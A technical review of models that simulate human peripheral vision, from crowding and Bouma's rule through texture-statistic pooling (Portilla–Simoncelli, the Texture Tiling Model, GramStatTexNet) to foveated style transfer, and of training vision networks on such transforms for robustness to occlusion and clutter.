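# Training vision networks on simulated peripheral vision: texture-statistic transforms and robustness to occlusion and clutter

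## What peripheral vision loses, and why one would simulate the loss

Peripheral vision is what a person sees away from the point where the eyes are directed. It covers nearly the whole visual field but is poorer than central vision, and vision scientists have long tried to specify how. One account is that the brain keeps a statistical description of each patch of the periphery, such as how much vertical structure it contains, but loses the exact location of each feature. Researchers have used this account to build image transforms, which are programs that remove roughly the same information from a photograph. Several groups then trained artificial neural networks on the transformed photographs to see whether the networks would behave more like people or cope better with difficult images.

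### Fixation, fovea and eccentricity

When a person looks around a room, their eyes hold almost still for a fraction of a second, then jump to another spot. Each pause is a fixation. Whatever the person fixates falls on the fovea, the part of the retina where light receptors are densest. Rosenholtz (2016), in *Capabilities and Limitations of Peripheral Vision*, puts the fovea at about the central 1.7° of the visual field, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length. It makes up 1% or less of the retina's surface, but half of the visual cortex processes its input, according to Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*.

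Degrees here measure visual angle, the angle an object spans at the eye. Eccentricity is a point's distance from fixation, also in degrees. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024) estimate in *COCO-Periph* that a full-screen picture on a laptop spans 20° to 40°, so its side edges are at 10° to 20° eccentricity when the viewer looks at its middle.

### Lost resolution and crowding

Peripheral vision loses resolution, but less than popular accounts of a blurry periphery suggest. At 10° eccentricity, the finest detail a person can make out is about four times as large as in the fovea, which is still small. Rosenholtz traces part of the exaggeration to a well-known chart by Stuart Anstis, who in 1974 measured the smallest letter that people could identify at each eccentricity. The version that usually circulates shows letters at ten times that size, which makes the decline look ten times as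 steep. Even when Antonio Torralba shrank photographs of scenes to 32 by 32 pixels, observers still recognised the kind of scene and many of the objects. Peripheral vision must have other limits, since the loss of resolution alone would still let people read a page of ordinary print without moving their eyes.

Crowding is the failure to recognise a peripheral object because other things lie near it. *SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) gives a demonstration that anyone can repeat on paper. A small cross has a lone A some way to its left and the word BOARD to its right, placed so that the two A's are about equally far from the cross. A reader who fixates the cross will probably name the left-hand A at once and have trouble with the right-hand one. The letters of the word may seem to change places, or to turn into letter-like shapes assembled from parts of their neighbours. The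 A becomes legible again if the letters beside it, called flankers, are moved far enough away. The same happens with faces, bars and everyday objects.

Blur cannot produce this effect. The two A's have the same size and eccentricity, so a blur strong enough to make the A in the word unreadable would also make the lone A unreadable. People also report seeing sharp strokes in the wrong places in the crowded letters, not blurred ones.

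Yatikci, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence against blur, from a different kind of task, in a conference abstract titled *Modelling information loss in the periphery*. They fitted a blur model to an illusion in which small lines on a grid vanish from the periphery while the grid stays visible. The fitted model captured much of the illusion but did not account for how well 20 observers searched for an odd item in a display. They also tested four networks that compress an image through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it. All four failed on the search task too, so the failure of blur does not by itself show that any particular alternative is correct.

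### Bouma's rule

Under Bouma's rule, flankers interfere with recognising a letter when they fall within a critical spacing that grows in proportion to eccentricity and is about half of it. *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes* (Coates, Ludowici and Chung, 2021) re-examines the 1970 data behind the rule. Herman Bouma flashed lowercase letters for 200 milliseconds to the left or right of fixation, either alone or between two x's. At 5° eccentricity, his observers named about 80% of the lone letters. They did just as well between x's when an empty gap of about 2.4° separated the letter from each x, but fell below 60% when the gap shrank to 1.5°. Interference therefore began at roughly half the eccentricity, and results at other eccentricities were similar. At 10°, the rule implies that anything within about 5° of a letter can make it harder to recognise.

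There is stronger evidence that critical spacing grows in proportion to eccentricity than that it equals half the eccentricity. In *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023) tracked observers' gaze and found that a straight line relating critical spacing to eccentricity explained 82% of the variance in their measurements. After they corrected for differences of method, the slope was 0.24 in their data, 0.35 in Bouma's, and 0.30 on average across five modern studies. The estimate depends heavily on how large a drop in accuracy counts as crowding. From Bouma's data, Coates and colleagues get a fraction of 0.15 to 0.3 if they put the critical spacing where accuracy has fallen to 60% of its unflanked level, and 0.6 to 0.7 if they put it at 90%. Flankers on the line running out from fixation also interfere over nearly twice the distance of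 flankers placed at right angles to it.

The rule also describes a simple situation, a target with a few flankers on a blank background. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, warns against applying it to crowding in general, because flankers can stop interfering altogether when they form a visual group with an added background. Such groupings are common in real scenes.

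### The summary-statistic hypothesis

Bouma's rule predicts when crowding will happen, but not what the observer will still perceive. Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz (2009), in *A summary-statistic representation in peripheral vision explains visual crowding*, hypothesized that the visual system divides the field into overlapping pooling regions, small at the fovea and larger with eccentricity, and computes summary statistics within each one. These statistics are the averages, variances and correlations of the responses of edge detectors tuned to various orientations and scales. They record that a region contains vertical strokes, and that vertical strokes tend to meet horizontal ones, but not where the strokes are.

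This explains both A's in the demonstration. When a letter has a pooling region to itself, the statistics specify it, give or take a small shift in position. When five letters share a region, their strokes go into the same averages, and many different arrangements of strokes would give the same statistics.

Testing the idea requires knowing what a person could do with the statistics alone. Balas and colleagues used an existing texture-synthesis algorithm to generate new images, which they called mongrels, with approximately the same statistics as a given display. Their reasoning resembles how one might check a simulator of colour blindness. One can test whether normal viewers given the simulation fail at the same tasks as colour-blind viewers given the original, even though nobody can establish that the two pictures look the same to the two groups. Similarly, if people looking straight at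 mongrels find the same letters hard to identify as people seeing the originals in peripheral vision, the statistics keep and discard about the right information.

Three observers, one of them an author, fixated a cross while a letter appeared for 250 milliseconds at 14° to the right, inside a hexagon of flankers. They then chose which of four possible letters it was. The flankers were about 3° from the target, well inside the 7° critical spacing that Bouma's rule gives for that eccentricity. They were bars, arcs, other letters or pictures of objects, in nine conditions that ranged from easy to hard. Six other people then sorted the mongrels, printed on cards, into four piles according to which letter they thought the original had contained. They could look directly at the cards and had no time limit.

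Across the nine conditions, sorting accuracy explained about two thirds of the variation in peripheral accuracy (R² = 0.65). That is close to the ceiling, because the three peripheral observers' accuracies predicted one another with an average R² of 0.74. The fitted line had a slope of 1.2, which did not differ significantly from the 1 expected of a perfect match. This is a weak check with only nine data points. The reported test implies a standard error of roughly a third, so slopes some way from 1 would also have passed.

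A small pilot study is in some respects more informative, because its prediction came from the mongrels themselves. Mongrels made from a block of four upright A's sometimes contained an upside-down A. If peripheral vision keeps only the statistics that mongrels preserve, people should be unable to tell whether a crowded block contains an upside-down A. Eight people viewing blocks at about 10° were right 55% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

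These results all concern letters in a single pooling region. They are evidence about which tasks the surviving information supports, and Balas and colleagues say that mongrels are not meant to show what peripheral vision looks like to the viewer.

### Networks, and three ways to make recognition hard

The recognisers that researchers have trained on simulated peripheral images are mostly convolutional networks, which turn the pixel values of an image into scores for a list of labels. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of numbers, across the image and records how well each patch matches each filter. One filter might respond to vertical edges. The next layer does the same to those records, and after several layers the filters respond to combinations such as corners or wheels. The numbers in the filters start out random. Training compares the network's scores with the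 correct labels for a large set of images and adjusts every number in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers usually test the trained network on new images from the same collection. A harder test uses a different kind of image without retraining the network, for instance by adding noise or taking the photographs from another source. Researchers call such images out of distribution, and a network is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy on them.

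An ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it has no fovea or periphery unless researchers simulate them by transforming its input images. If accuracy then falls, the transform may have destroyed information, or the images may be unlike anything in the training set. Harrington and colleagues raise the second possibility for their own transformed photographs.

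Occlusion, clutter and scene shift each make recognition hard for a different reason. Occlusion hides part of the target. If a van covers a bicycle's front wheel, a network trained to recognise bicycles can't use that wheel as evidence. Clutter is the density of objects and features around the target. In a rack of forty bicycles, one may be fully visible, but it is hard to work out which wheel belongs to which frame. Scene shift is a change of setting between training and test. A network trained on bicycles on city streets might have to label fully visible bicycles in workshops or on snow. For a network that labels whole scenes, the scenes themselves change, for example from kitchens photographed in one country to kitchens in another.

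Making a network more robust to occlusion can make it less robust to changes in an object's surroundings. Harrington and colleagues note that people guess the identity of a hidden object quite well from its surroundings. A network that relies on context could also do better under occlusion, but it would then be more likely to fail when the surroundings change. Crowding is a problem of clutter, so the letter experiments give no direct reason to expect that a simulated periphery would help with hidden parts or unfamiliar settings.

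### Two reasons to simulate the loss

One reason to put a simulated periphery in front of a network is to predict what people will see. The standard example is a driver and a hazard. Fridman and colleagues, who built a fast simulator for designers, show a road scene as it would appear to a driver looking at the centre stack, the panel of controls in the middle of the dashboard. In that view, the pedestrian ahead is no longer visible. Drivers do still use information from outside the fovea. Vater and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying and found that people use peripheral vision to monitor road edges and traffic signs, and even to steer. A designer therefore wants to know which hazards drivers will notice and which they will miss. A network used to predict this must miss what people miss, so a detector that finds every pedestrian would not help.

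The other reason to simulate the loss is robustness. Human vision handles many kinds of tasks even though most of its input is degraded, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that networks might benefit from the same strategy. Training on images without exact positions could, in principle, push a network towards features that survive disturbance, but this is a conjecture. The periphery may lose information only because the optic nerve is narrow and the cortex is limited in size, in which case a network without those limits has nothing to gain by copying the loss. Even if robustness does improve, the cause could be image degradation in general rather than the peripheral kind, so it is important to include a comparison network trained on, say, equally damaging blur.

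Reproducing human vision and making a network robust are separate aims, and for clutter they conflict. Human peripheral vision handles clutter badly, so a network that faithfully reproduced human crowding would too, and a network unaffected by clutter would be a poor model of a driver. When Harrington and colleagues trained an object detector on transformed photographs, its accuracy came closer to that of people and it became slightly more robust to corrupted images, but it still responded to clutter differently from people. Even an accurate transform may not make a network see as people do. Balas and colleagues checked their statistics mainly against human observers, and a network could receive exactly the information that the periphery keeps and still use it quite differently from a person. A crude transform that didn't resemble human vision much might still make a network more robust.

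## How texture statistics are pooled across the visual field

Balas and colleagues tested displays small enough to fit inside one pooling region. *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019) reports that they used a single region because no synthesis procedure yet existed for several overlapping ones. To simulate peripheral vision across a whole photograph, a program has to measure the statistics separately in many regions, with larger regions further from fixation, and then find a new image that matches all the measurements at once.

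The statistics come from research on visual texture. In *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) looked for a set of measurements such that any two textures with the same values would look alike. Béla Julesz had conjectured in 1962 that such a set exists. He proposed pixel statistics, such as how the brightness of one pixel relates to that of another a fixed distance away. He and his colleagues later disproved this proposal by constructing textures that matched in all pair and even triple pixel statistics but looked plainly different. Portilla and Simoncelli kept Julesz's idea but measured the responses of filters like those of early visual cortex instead of pixels.

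### The steerable pyramid

The first step sorts the image's structure by size and orientation. Portilla and Simoncelli used a steerable pyramid, a bank of filters applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller copies of the image. One filter extracts the finest detail. The program then applies four oriented filters to what remains. Each produces a subband, an image with strong values wherever the picture has structure near one orientation. The program next blurs the picture, halves its width and height, and applies the same four filters again, which now pick up structure twice as large. After four rounds there are 18 images, consisting of 16 oriented subbands, the fine detail and a small blurred remainder.

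Each oriented filter is a pair of filters, one that responds best to lines and one that responds best to edges. The program treats their responses at a point as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. The magnitude indicates how much structure of the given size and orientation is present, and the phase indicates what kind of structure it is. The phase is zero for a white line on a dark background, π for a dark line on a light background, and plus or minus π/2 for an edge, depending on which side is brighter.

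A program can rebuild the original image from the subbands, so the pyramid itself loses nothing. The loss comes from averaging.

### The statistics

*Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) describes how the program multiplies two subbands point by point and averages the product over a region. If horizontal and vertical structure tend to occur in the same places, the mean is high, and the region probably contains corners or crossings. The mean does not depend on where in the region these features are.

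Portilla and Simoncelli used four families of statistics, most of which have this form. At their settings the families contain 710 numbers.

| Family | What it measures | What it preserves | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistics | The distribution of brightness, in the image and in blurred copies | The proportions of light, dark and grey | 17 |
| Autocorrelation | How closely each blurred copy resembles itself after a small shift | Repeating patterns and an overall direction | 125 |
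| Magnitude correlations | Whether strong responses occur together at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales | Lines, edges, corners and bars | 472 |
| Cross-scale phase | How the phase of a response relates to the phase at the next coarser scale | The difference between lines and edges, and gradual shading | 96 |

Most of the 710 statistics describe relations between neighbouring positions. The program compares each of five blurred copies and 16 oriented subbands with itself at every shift within a 7-by-7 grid. Opposite shifts give the same value, so the 49 shifts yield only 25 distinct numbers per image, or 525 across the 21 images. The total depends heavily on the settings. By the same formulas, a 9-by-9 grid would raise it from 710 to 1,046.

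The phase statistics are the least intuitive. Near a line or an edge, the phase of the filter responses changes with distance from it, and it changes twice as fast at a fine scale as at the next coarser one. To compare the two scales, Portilla and Simoncelli first double the coarse phase. If *f* is the fine response and *c* the coarse response at the same point, they average

$$\frac{c^2 f^*}{|c|}$$

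where the star marks the complex conjugate. Squaring *c* doubles its phase, and dividing by its magnitude keeps the size of the response as it was. An edge and a line give different averages even if the magnitudes are equal.

Portilla and Simoncelli arrived at this set by trial and error. They synthesised a large library of greyscale textures, looked for the worst failures, and added a statistic to capture the most obvious missing feature. They then checked that the older statistics were still necessary by finding textures that came out wrong without them. When they left out the magnitude correlations, points of high contrast no longer lined up along edges. When they left out the phase statistics, objects looked flatter and shadows lost their structure. Many individual textures needed far fewer than 710 numbers. They chose the statistics by informally comparing textures by eye, without considering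 peripheral vision, so the set's later success with crowded letters was not by design.

### Synthesis from noise

To show what the statistics keep, the program needs an image that shares them with the original but is otherwise random. Let *x* be the original image, *y* a candidate, and φ with subscripts *k* and *r* the value of statistic *k* in pooling region *r*. The program looks for the candidate with the smallest total mismatch:

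$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{r}\sum_{k}\left[\phi_{k,r}(y)-\phi_{k,r}(x)\right]^2$$

For a statistic that correlates subbands *i* and *j*,

$$\phi_{k,r}(y)=\sum_{p}w_r(p)\,b_i(p)\,b_j(p)$$

where *p* runs over the positions in the image, *b* is the value of a subband of *y* at that position, and *w* is the weight of the position in region *r*, which is zero outside the region. The sum over *p* is the step that discards location.

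The original has a mismatch of zero, and so do a huge number of other images. If the program starts from random noise, it will almost certainly end at one of the others, and different noise will lead to a different result. Two images with zero mismatch are metamers of the model because the model represents them identically, though people may still be able to tell them apart.

Portilla and Simoncelli, who had only one region, matched one group of statistics at a time instead of minimising this sum directly. Their program worked from coarse scales to fine, changing the image as little as possible to give each group its correct values. Each correction slightly disturbed the others, so the program repeated the cycle, usually about 50 times. They had no proof that the procedure would converge, but it did for the hundreds of textures they tried. Later programs compute how the mismatch changes with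 every pixel and adjust all the pixels together.

### Regions that grow with eccentricity

Peripheral models compute texture statistics within overlapping pooling regions, as Balas and colleagues proposed. If a program computed one set of statistics for a whole street scene, the synthesised image would have bits of window, road and sky all over it. *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* (Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari, 2019) describes the Texture Tiling Model (TTM), in which the pooling regions grow linearly with eccentricity.

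A region's diameter is then its eccentricity multiplied by the scaling factor. With a scaling factor of 0.5 and 16 pixels per degree, the resolution that TTM normally assumes, regions at 10° are 5° across, or 80 pixels. The table uses these values for an object 30 pixels wide, a little under 2°, at increasing eccentricities. For simplicity, it treats the object and the regions as squares and assumes 710 statistics per region.

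| Eccentricity | Region width | Object's share of the region's area | Pixels per statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 40 pixels | 56% | 2 |
| 10° | 80 pixels | 14% | 9 |
| 15° | 120 pixels | 6% | 20 |
| 20° | 160 pixels | 4% | 36 |

At 5° the object nearly fills a region, leaving no room for a second object of the same size. The statistics mostly describe the object, which should stay recognisable with some edges slightly out of place. A region at 10° has room for four such objects, so the strokes of one can mix with those of three neighbours. At 15° there is room for 16, and at 20° for 25. In a crowded shop window at 20°, the object would contribute little to the average of a large patch, and the synthesised image would probably show a texture of object-like fragments. The same object on a blank wall would have nothing to mix with and would be much easier to make out, although it might appear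 some distance from its true position.

The overlap between regions limits how far a feature can move. Each point belongs to several regions, and the transformed image has to match the averages for all of them, so a large shift would throw off at least one. The remaining uncertainty about position is still large enough that Harrington and colleagues allowed for it when they scored object detectors on transformed images. They extended the box around each target by half the width of a pooling region, which in this example would be 20 pixels at 5° and 80 pixels at 20°.

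The factor of 0.5 is an illustration, and TTM's region sizes depend on a parameter called the pooling rate. Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari tie the growth of the regions to Bouma's rule, which puts TTM in the same general range. Bouma's fraction describes the distance from a target to a flanker, but it also bears on the diameter of a region, because a circle can contain the centres of both letters only if its diameter is at least that distance. So if regions overlap densely and flankers start to interfere at half the eccentricity, the regions should be about half the eccentricity wide. Since estimates of Bouma's fraction vary widely, the behavioural data are compatible with a wide range of scaling factors.

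### Two models with the same machinery

Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli published a pooling model of the whole visual field in 2011, and Rosenholtz's group published the full version of TTM in 2012. Fridman and colleagues point out that the two models have much in common, since both measure Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics in overlapping regions that grow linearly with eccentricity.

But the two groups had different aims. Freeman and Simoncelli proposed that the brain's visual area V2 performs computations of this kind, and their model is often known among vision scientists as the V2 model. The statistics have physiological support. *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such correlations drove V2 responses in macaques and humans. Freeman and Simoncelli also used their model to make images that people should be unable to tell apart.

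Rosenholtz's group mostly uses TTM to predict how well people will do a task. Its outputs, called mongrels, do not have to be indistinguishable from the original. In notes to a set of examples, Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari explain that a detail that is clear in the mongrels should be readily available to peripheral vision, while one that is not consistently clear should be hard to perceive or lost. This test requires several mongrels, because a letter might be intact in any one of them by chance.

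In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) accept that mongrels preserve enough information to explain how people perform many peripheral tasks. But they found that the same statistics were insufficient to match how scenes look, at least when pooled over Freeman and Simoncelli's regions at sizes small enough to help and large enough to compute. Performance is more relevant for a network that has to predict whether a driver will notice a pedestrian. An experiment that treats transformed photographs as what a person sees would also need the statistics to match appearance.

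### What TTM predicts about behaviour

Crowding was the first test of the statistics, and later work made the predictions more specific. Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2016), in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, collected judgments of mongrels made from the displays in three earlier crowding studies by other groups, and compared them with the original data. Some of the mongrels show why certain displays produce more crowding. Three identical letters in a row survive better than three different ones, because a repeated letter forms a coherent texture and the statistics describe textures well. In displays where a tilted bar crosses a vertical one, whole objects may change places in the mongrel while the bars still cross at the right point, so the statistics can preserve how an object's parts are arranged without preserving the object's location.

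Visual search is a less obvious application of pooled statistics. A person searching for something must use peripheral vision to decide where to look next. Most patches of the periphery contain only distractors, and one also contains the target. If that patch's statistics clearly differ from the others', the person can look straight at it. Otherwise, they have to move their eyes around the display until they find the target.

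Pooling offers an alternative to a well-known explanation based on attention. A rotated T is hard to distinguish from a rotated L, which consists of the same two strokes. According to the traditional view, people need selective attention to bind the strokes into a letter, and they can attend to only a little at a time. Rosenholtz, Huang and Ehinger (2012), in *Rethinking the Role of Top-Down Attention in Vision*, instead attributed such effects to information already lost in peripheral vision.

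*Cube search, revisited* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) addresses an apparently serious problem for accounts of search based on two-dimensional image statistics. People quickly find a shaded cube lit from a different direction than the cubes around it, but the search is harder when flat patterns with similar shading replace the cubes. This suggests that three-dimensional shape helps them, and two-dimensional statistics might miss that shape. The paper found that the two kinds of display also differ in fairly low-level image statistics. The more informative these statistics were, the better observers could tell patches with a target from patches without one in peripheral vision, which in turn predicted how easy the search was over a wide range of conditions. Cube search was also not unexpectedly easy when judged against several classic search tasks. These results answer the objection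 about why people find the odd cube so fast, but they don't show that the account can predict search in every possible display of cubes.

Ehinger and Rosenholtz (2016), in *A General Account of Peripheral Encoding Also Predicts Scene Perception Performance*, extended the model to what people can tell about a scene at a glance, including tasks relevant to navigation. They also warned that scene tasks alone may not be ideal for distinguishing between models. People can recognise scenes in pictures only 32 pixels wide, so they will also recognise them under many different transforms, and their success is weak evidence that any particular transform is right. Crowding and search are more demanding tests because blur and pooled statistics predict different results for them.

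Strasburger's point that flankers can stop interfering when they form a group is still hard to explain with fixed pooling regions. TTM has no separate stage that groups features before averaging them, so anything added to the region goes into the same statistics. The model might still capture some of these effects, since it represents coherent textures better than jumbled ones and a group of identical flankers is a coherent texture. But a general account of grouping would need to show this for many displays, and the visual system may group features before it pools them.

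### The cost of a transformed image

Portilla and Simoncelli needed about 20 minutes to synthesise a 256 by 256 pixel texture on a desktop computer of their day. DuTell and colleagues timed a Matlab version at 35 seconds on a recent laptop. TTM is much slower because it has to match the statistics of many overlapping regions at once, and a change that improves the match in one region can worsen it in neighbouring regions. Harrington and colleagues report that one image took about six hours on one processor core. At that rate, a core would produce four images a day, while a training set may contain more than 100,000.

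Brown, DuTell and colleagues wrote a version for graphics processors in 2021. It replaces TTM's region-by-region procedure with gradient descent, which adjusts pixels to reduce the mismatch. DuTell and colleagues, who use the same pooling method, explain that the program first warps the image so that the periphery shrinks relative to the centre. Regions that would have grown with eccentricity are now all the same size, so the program can process them in parallel. It reverses the warp after synthesis. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that this and other newer methods are faster, but note that most are still too slow to run during training and that none has been tested against human performance as much as TTM.

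Fridman and colleagues avoided the optimisation by training a network on 1,000 photographs and their TTM versions to convert a photograph in a single pass. The network takes about 700 milliseconds per image, which is 21,000 times faster than TTM. Its faithfulness to TTM is harder to establish, because TTM gives a different output for every starting patch of noise, and a good imitation need not match any particular TTM image pixel by pixel.

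Harrington and colleagues chose to run the synthesis once and store the results in a dataset named COCO-Periph. To do this, they needed images that were not tied to one fixation point. A normal TTM image is correct only for a person looking at one particular spot, and moving the fixation requires running the whole synthesis again. Their uniform TTM gives every pooling region the size it would have at one chosen eccentricity, such as 15°. No real observer could see a picture this way, because every part of it would have to be 15° from fixation, but it lets researchers measure how a network performs at 15° wherever the object is in the image.

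The regions in uniform TTM overlap by 60% and lie on a diamond-shaped lattice, to resemble the original arrangement. The original program processes regions in a spiral from the fovea to the edge and back. This left visible artefacts when all the regions were the same size, so Harrington and colleagues switched to a random order, which removed them. Each image takes two to three hours to generate. Images for 5° take longest, because their regions are smaller and more are needed to cover the picture.

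Harrington and colleagues assemble a view for any fixation from the stored images, a method they call pseudo-foveation. The program places a disc of the original photograph at the chosen fixation point, surrounds it with rings from the 5°, 10°, 15° and 20° images, each centred on its own eccentricity, and blends the borders. This takes about 50 milliseconds, fast enough to choose a new fixation every time a network sees the image. Region size increases in steps rather than smoothly, but this seems to do little harm for this purpose, as object detectors performed similarly on uniform, original and pseudo-foveated images.

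### Replacing the hand-picked statistics

All of these methods use statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli selected by eye in 2000. GramStatTexNet, which DuTell and colleagues introduced in 2026, follows a simpler rule and correlates every image that the filter bank produces with every other.

The full set contains 28,929 statistics. Four orientations, six scales and three colour channels give 72 oriented subbands, and the system uses the real part, imaginary part and magnitude of each, which makes 216 images. Another 21 blurred images and three images of the finest detail bring the total to 240. Pairing these images, including each with itself, gives 28,920 statistics. The other nine are simple statistics of the pixel colours.

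DuTell and colleagues compare GramStatTexNet's 28,929 statistics with about 8,400 for the classical model, so for colour images GramStatTexNet has roughly three and a half times as many. Portilla and Simoncelli reported 710 for the classical model, but that count is for a greyscale image at the settings of the original paper, while the 8,400 come from an official extension of the software to colour images. DuTell and colleagues do not break down the 8,400, but an increase of almost 12 times is unsurprising. Measuring three colour channels separately would triple the count to 2,130, and correlations between the channels would add many more, since three times as many images form about nine times as many pairs. Comparing 28,929 with 710 would give a factor of 40, most of it due to colour.

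DuTell and colleagues compared GramStatTexNet with the classical model on 141 texture photographs in 47 categories. GramStatTexNet produced better matches in most categories on all nine automatic measures of similarity, winning between 30 and 46 categories depending on the measure. Its statistics are correlations between pairs of images, grouped into named families by whether the two images differ in orientation, scale, colour, phase or several of these. To find out which correlations matter, DuTell and colleagues synthesised textures with one family missing or with one family alone.

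No family of statistics was sufficient by itself. The largest, which contains 15,336 correlations between images that differ in phase and in at least one other attribute, gave visibly degraded textures when used alone, yet removing it did little visible damage. The only clearly necessary family pairs the blurred images and finest detail with the oriented subbands, or with each other. The statistics are evidently very redundant. DuTell and colleagues also ranked all of them by how useful they were for recognising two crops of the same texture, and obtained acceptable results from the top 5,000. Random sets of 5,000 did better, and in some cases 1,000 random statistics were enough, so ranking statistics by how well they help recognise textures is apparently not the best way to choose those needed to recreate them.

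DuTell and colleagues also conclude that the classical approach captures only a fraction of what matters, but their experiment supports this less well. When they kept only the 1,758 statistics that most resemble the classical ones, the textures only coarsely resembled the originals. But GramStatTexNet correlates its images at matching positions, without the small shifts that account for 525 of Portilla and Simoncelli's 710 statistics. The reduced set therefore leaves out most of the classical model, and its poor results may be due as much to the missing shifts as to the missing combinations of attributes.

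The same statistics work in pooling regions. DuTell and colleagues used the warping method to divide a photograph into 115 regions and produce images that are sharp at the centre and increasingly distorted towards the edge. This was no faster than uniform TTM, taking two to four hours per image on a powerful graphics processor. It also used 3.3 million statistics to describe a photograph of 1.2 million values. Using 5,000 statistics per region reduced the total to 575,000, and the images still looked good.

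These totals show that the amount of information a transform discards depends on its statistics as well as its region size. A colour patch smaller than about 98 by 98 pixels contains fewer values than GramStatTexNet has statistics, so the transform has little freedom to rearrange it. For the classical greyscale set, the threshold is about 27 by 27 pixels. Two transforms with the same scaling factor can therefore lose very different amounts of information, and a scaling factor that suits human vision with one set of statistics may be wrong with another. DuTell and colleagues have not yet tested their peripheral images on human observers, so it is unknown which region size, if any, would make the images match human vision.

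## A faster transform: foveated style transfer

Freeman and Simoncelli's model and TTM are slow because they produce their output through a long series of small corrections. In *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer*, Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein (2017) replaced these corrections with style transfer, a computer graphics technique that redraws one picture in the style of another, such as a photograph of a street in the brushwork of a painting. Their foveated texture transform, published in final form in 2019, redraws random noise in the style of each patch of a photograph.

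Deza and colleagues report that Freeman and Simoncelli's program takes six hours for a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels and about a day for a colour one. The foveated texture transform takes roughly a second. They estimate a thousandfold speed-up, which seems conservative, since six hours is 21,600 seconds.

### From photograph to code and back

The transform first passes the photograph through an encoder made of the early layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. For a photograph 512 pixels square, the encoder produces a code with 512 channels. Each channel is a 64 by 64 grid of numbers that record how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. The program also gives a patch of random noise the same colour mean and variance as the photograph, then encodes it.

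The program then divides the grid into smooth-edged pooling regions that grow with eccentricity. At a scaling factor of 0.5, there are 125 pooling regions, plus a fovea about 3° in radius that keeps its original code. In each pooling region, the program gives the noise the photograph's texture, then moves the photograph's code partway towards the textured noise. Finally, a decoder network turns the altered code into a picture. Huang and Belongie built and trained the decoder to turn codes back into images, so the peripheral distortion comes from the change to the code.

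The encoder and decoder change an image slightly even when no peripheral distortion is applied. Deza and colleagues added another network to repair small artefacts, and they report an average similarity of 0.86 between photographs and their undistorted reconstructions, where identical images score 1. A fair control network should therefore train on images that have passed through the same encoder and decoder with the distortion switched off.

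### What the normalisation keeps and what it discards

The step that gives the noise its texture is adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, introduced it so that a single network could apply any style without retraining. For a content code *x* and a style code *y*,

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

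where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one channel over all positions. The program applies the formula to each channel separately. It shifts and stretches the channel until its mean and standard deviation equal those of the style, and the high and low values stay where they were in *x*. When *x* is a photograph and *y* a painting, the result has the photograph's layout. In the foveated texture transform *x* is noise, so the layout is random.

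A toy example shows what information is lost. Suppose a region has four positions and two channels, one for vertical strokes and one for horizontal strokes. The two kinds of stroke always occur together in the patch with corners and never in the patch with separate strokes.

| Code | Vertical channel | Horizontal channel | Mean and standard deviation | Average product of the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
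| Patch with corners | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2 and 2 in both | 8 |
| Patch with separate strokes | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 and 2 in both | 0 |
| Noise | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 5, 1, 1, 5 | 2 and 1; 3 and 2 | 6 |
| Noise after AdaIN, with either patch as style | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 2 and 2 in both | 4 |

The two patches have the same means and standard deviations, so AdaIN produces the same result from both. The average product of the two channels in that result is 4, as expected for uncorrelated channels that each have a mean of 2. In general, shifting and stretching a channel cannot change its correlation with another channel or with a displaced copy of itself, so all such correlations in the textured noise come from the original noise.

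Three of Portilla and Simoncelli's four families of statistics have no direct counterpart in AdaIN. AdaIN matches autocorrelations only at zero shift, where they amount to a variance. It has no equivalent of the correlations between the magnitudes of different orientations and scales. It also has no cross-scale phase statistics, and the single VGG-19 layer that the transform uses provides no second scale for comparison.

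The loss is smaller than this list suggests, because the channels of VGG-19 are much more complex than the filters of a steerable pyramid. At the layer the transform uses, a single channel may respond to corners or to a particular weave, and its mean then carries information that Portilla and Simoncelli needed an explicit correlation to capture. How much of the missing information the means recover depends on which features VGG-19 learned.

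Earlier style-transfer programs kept the correlations between channels in a Gram matrix, a table that lists, for each pair of channels, the product of their values summed over all positions. For 512 channels the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, whereas AdaIN uses 1,024 numbers. Huang and Belongie report that training their decoder with Gram matrices gave similar results, but they were judging artistic style, where a misplaced stroke does little harm.

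### How far each region moves

If the program simply replaced each region's code with textured noise, larger structures such as the outline of a car would disappear. Earlier experiments by Thomas Wallis and colleagues had shown that people notice when a pooling region keeps its texture statistics and loses its structure. Deza and colleagues therefore mix the two codes. For region *i*, with original code *C* and textured noise *S*, the new code is

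$$T_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,C_i+\alpha_i\,S_i$$

A mixing coefficient α of 0 leaves the region as it was, and a coefficient of 1 leaves only texture.

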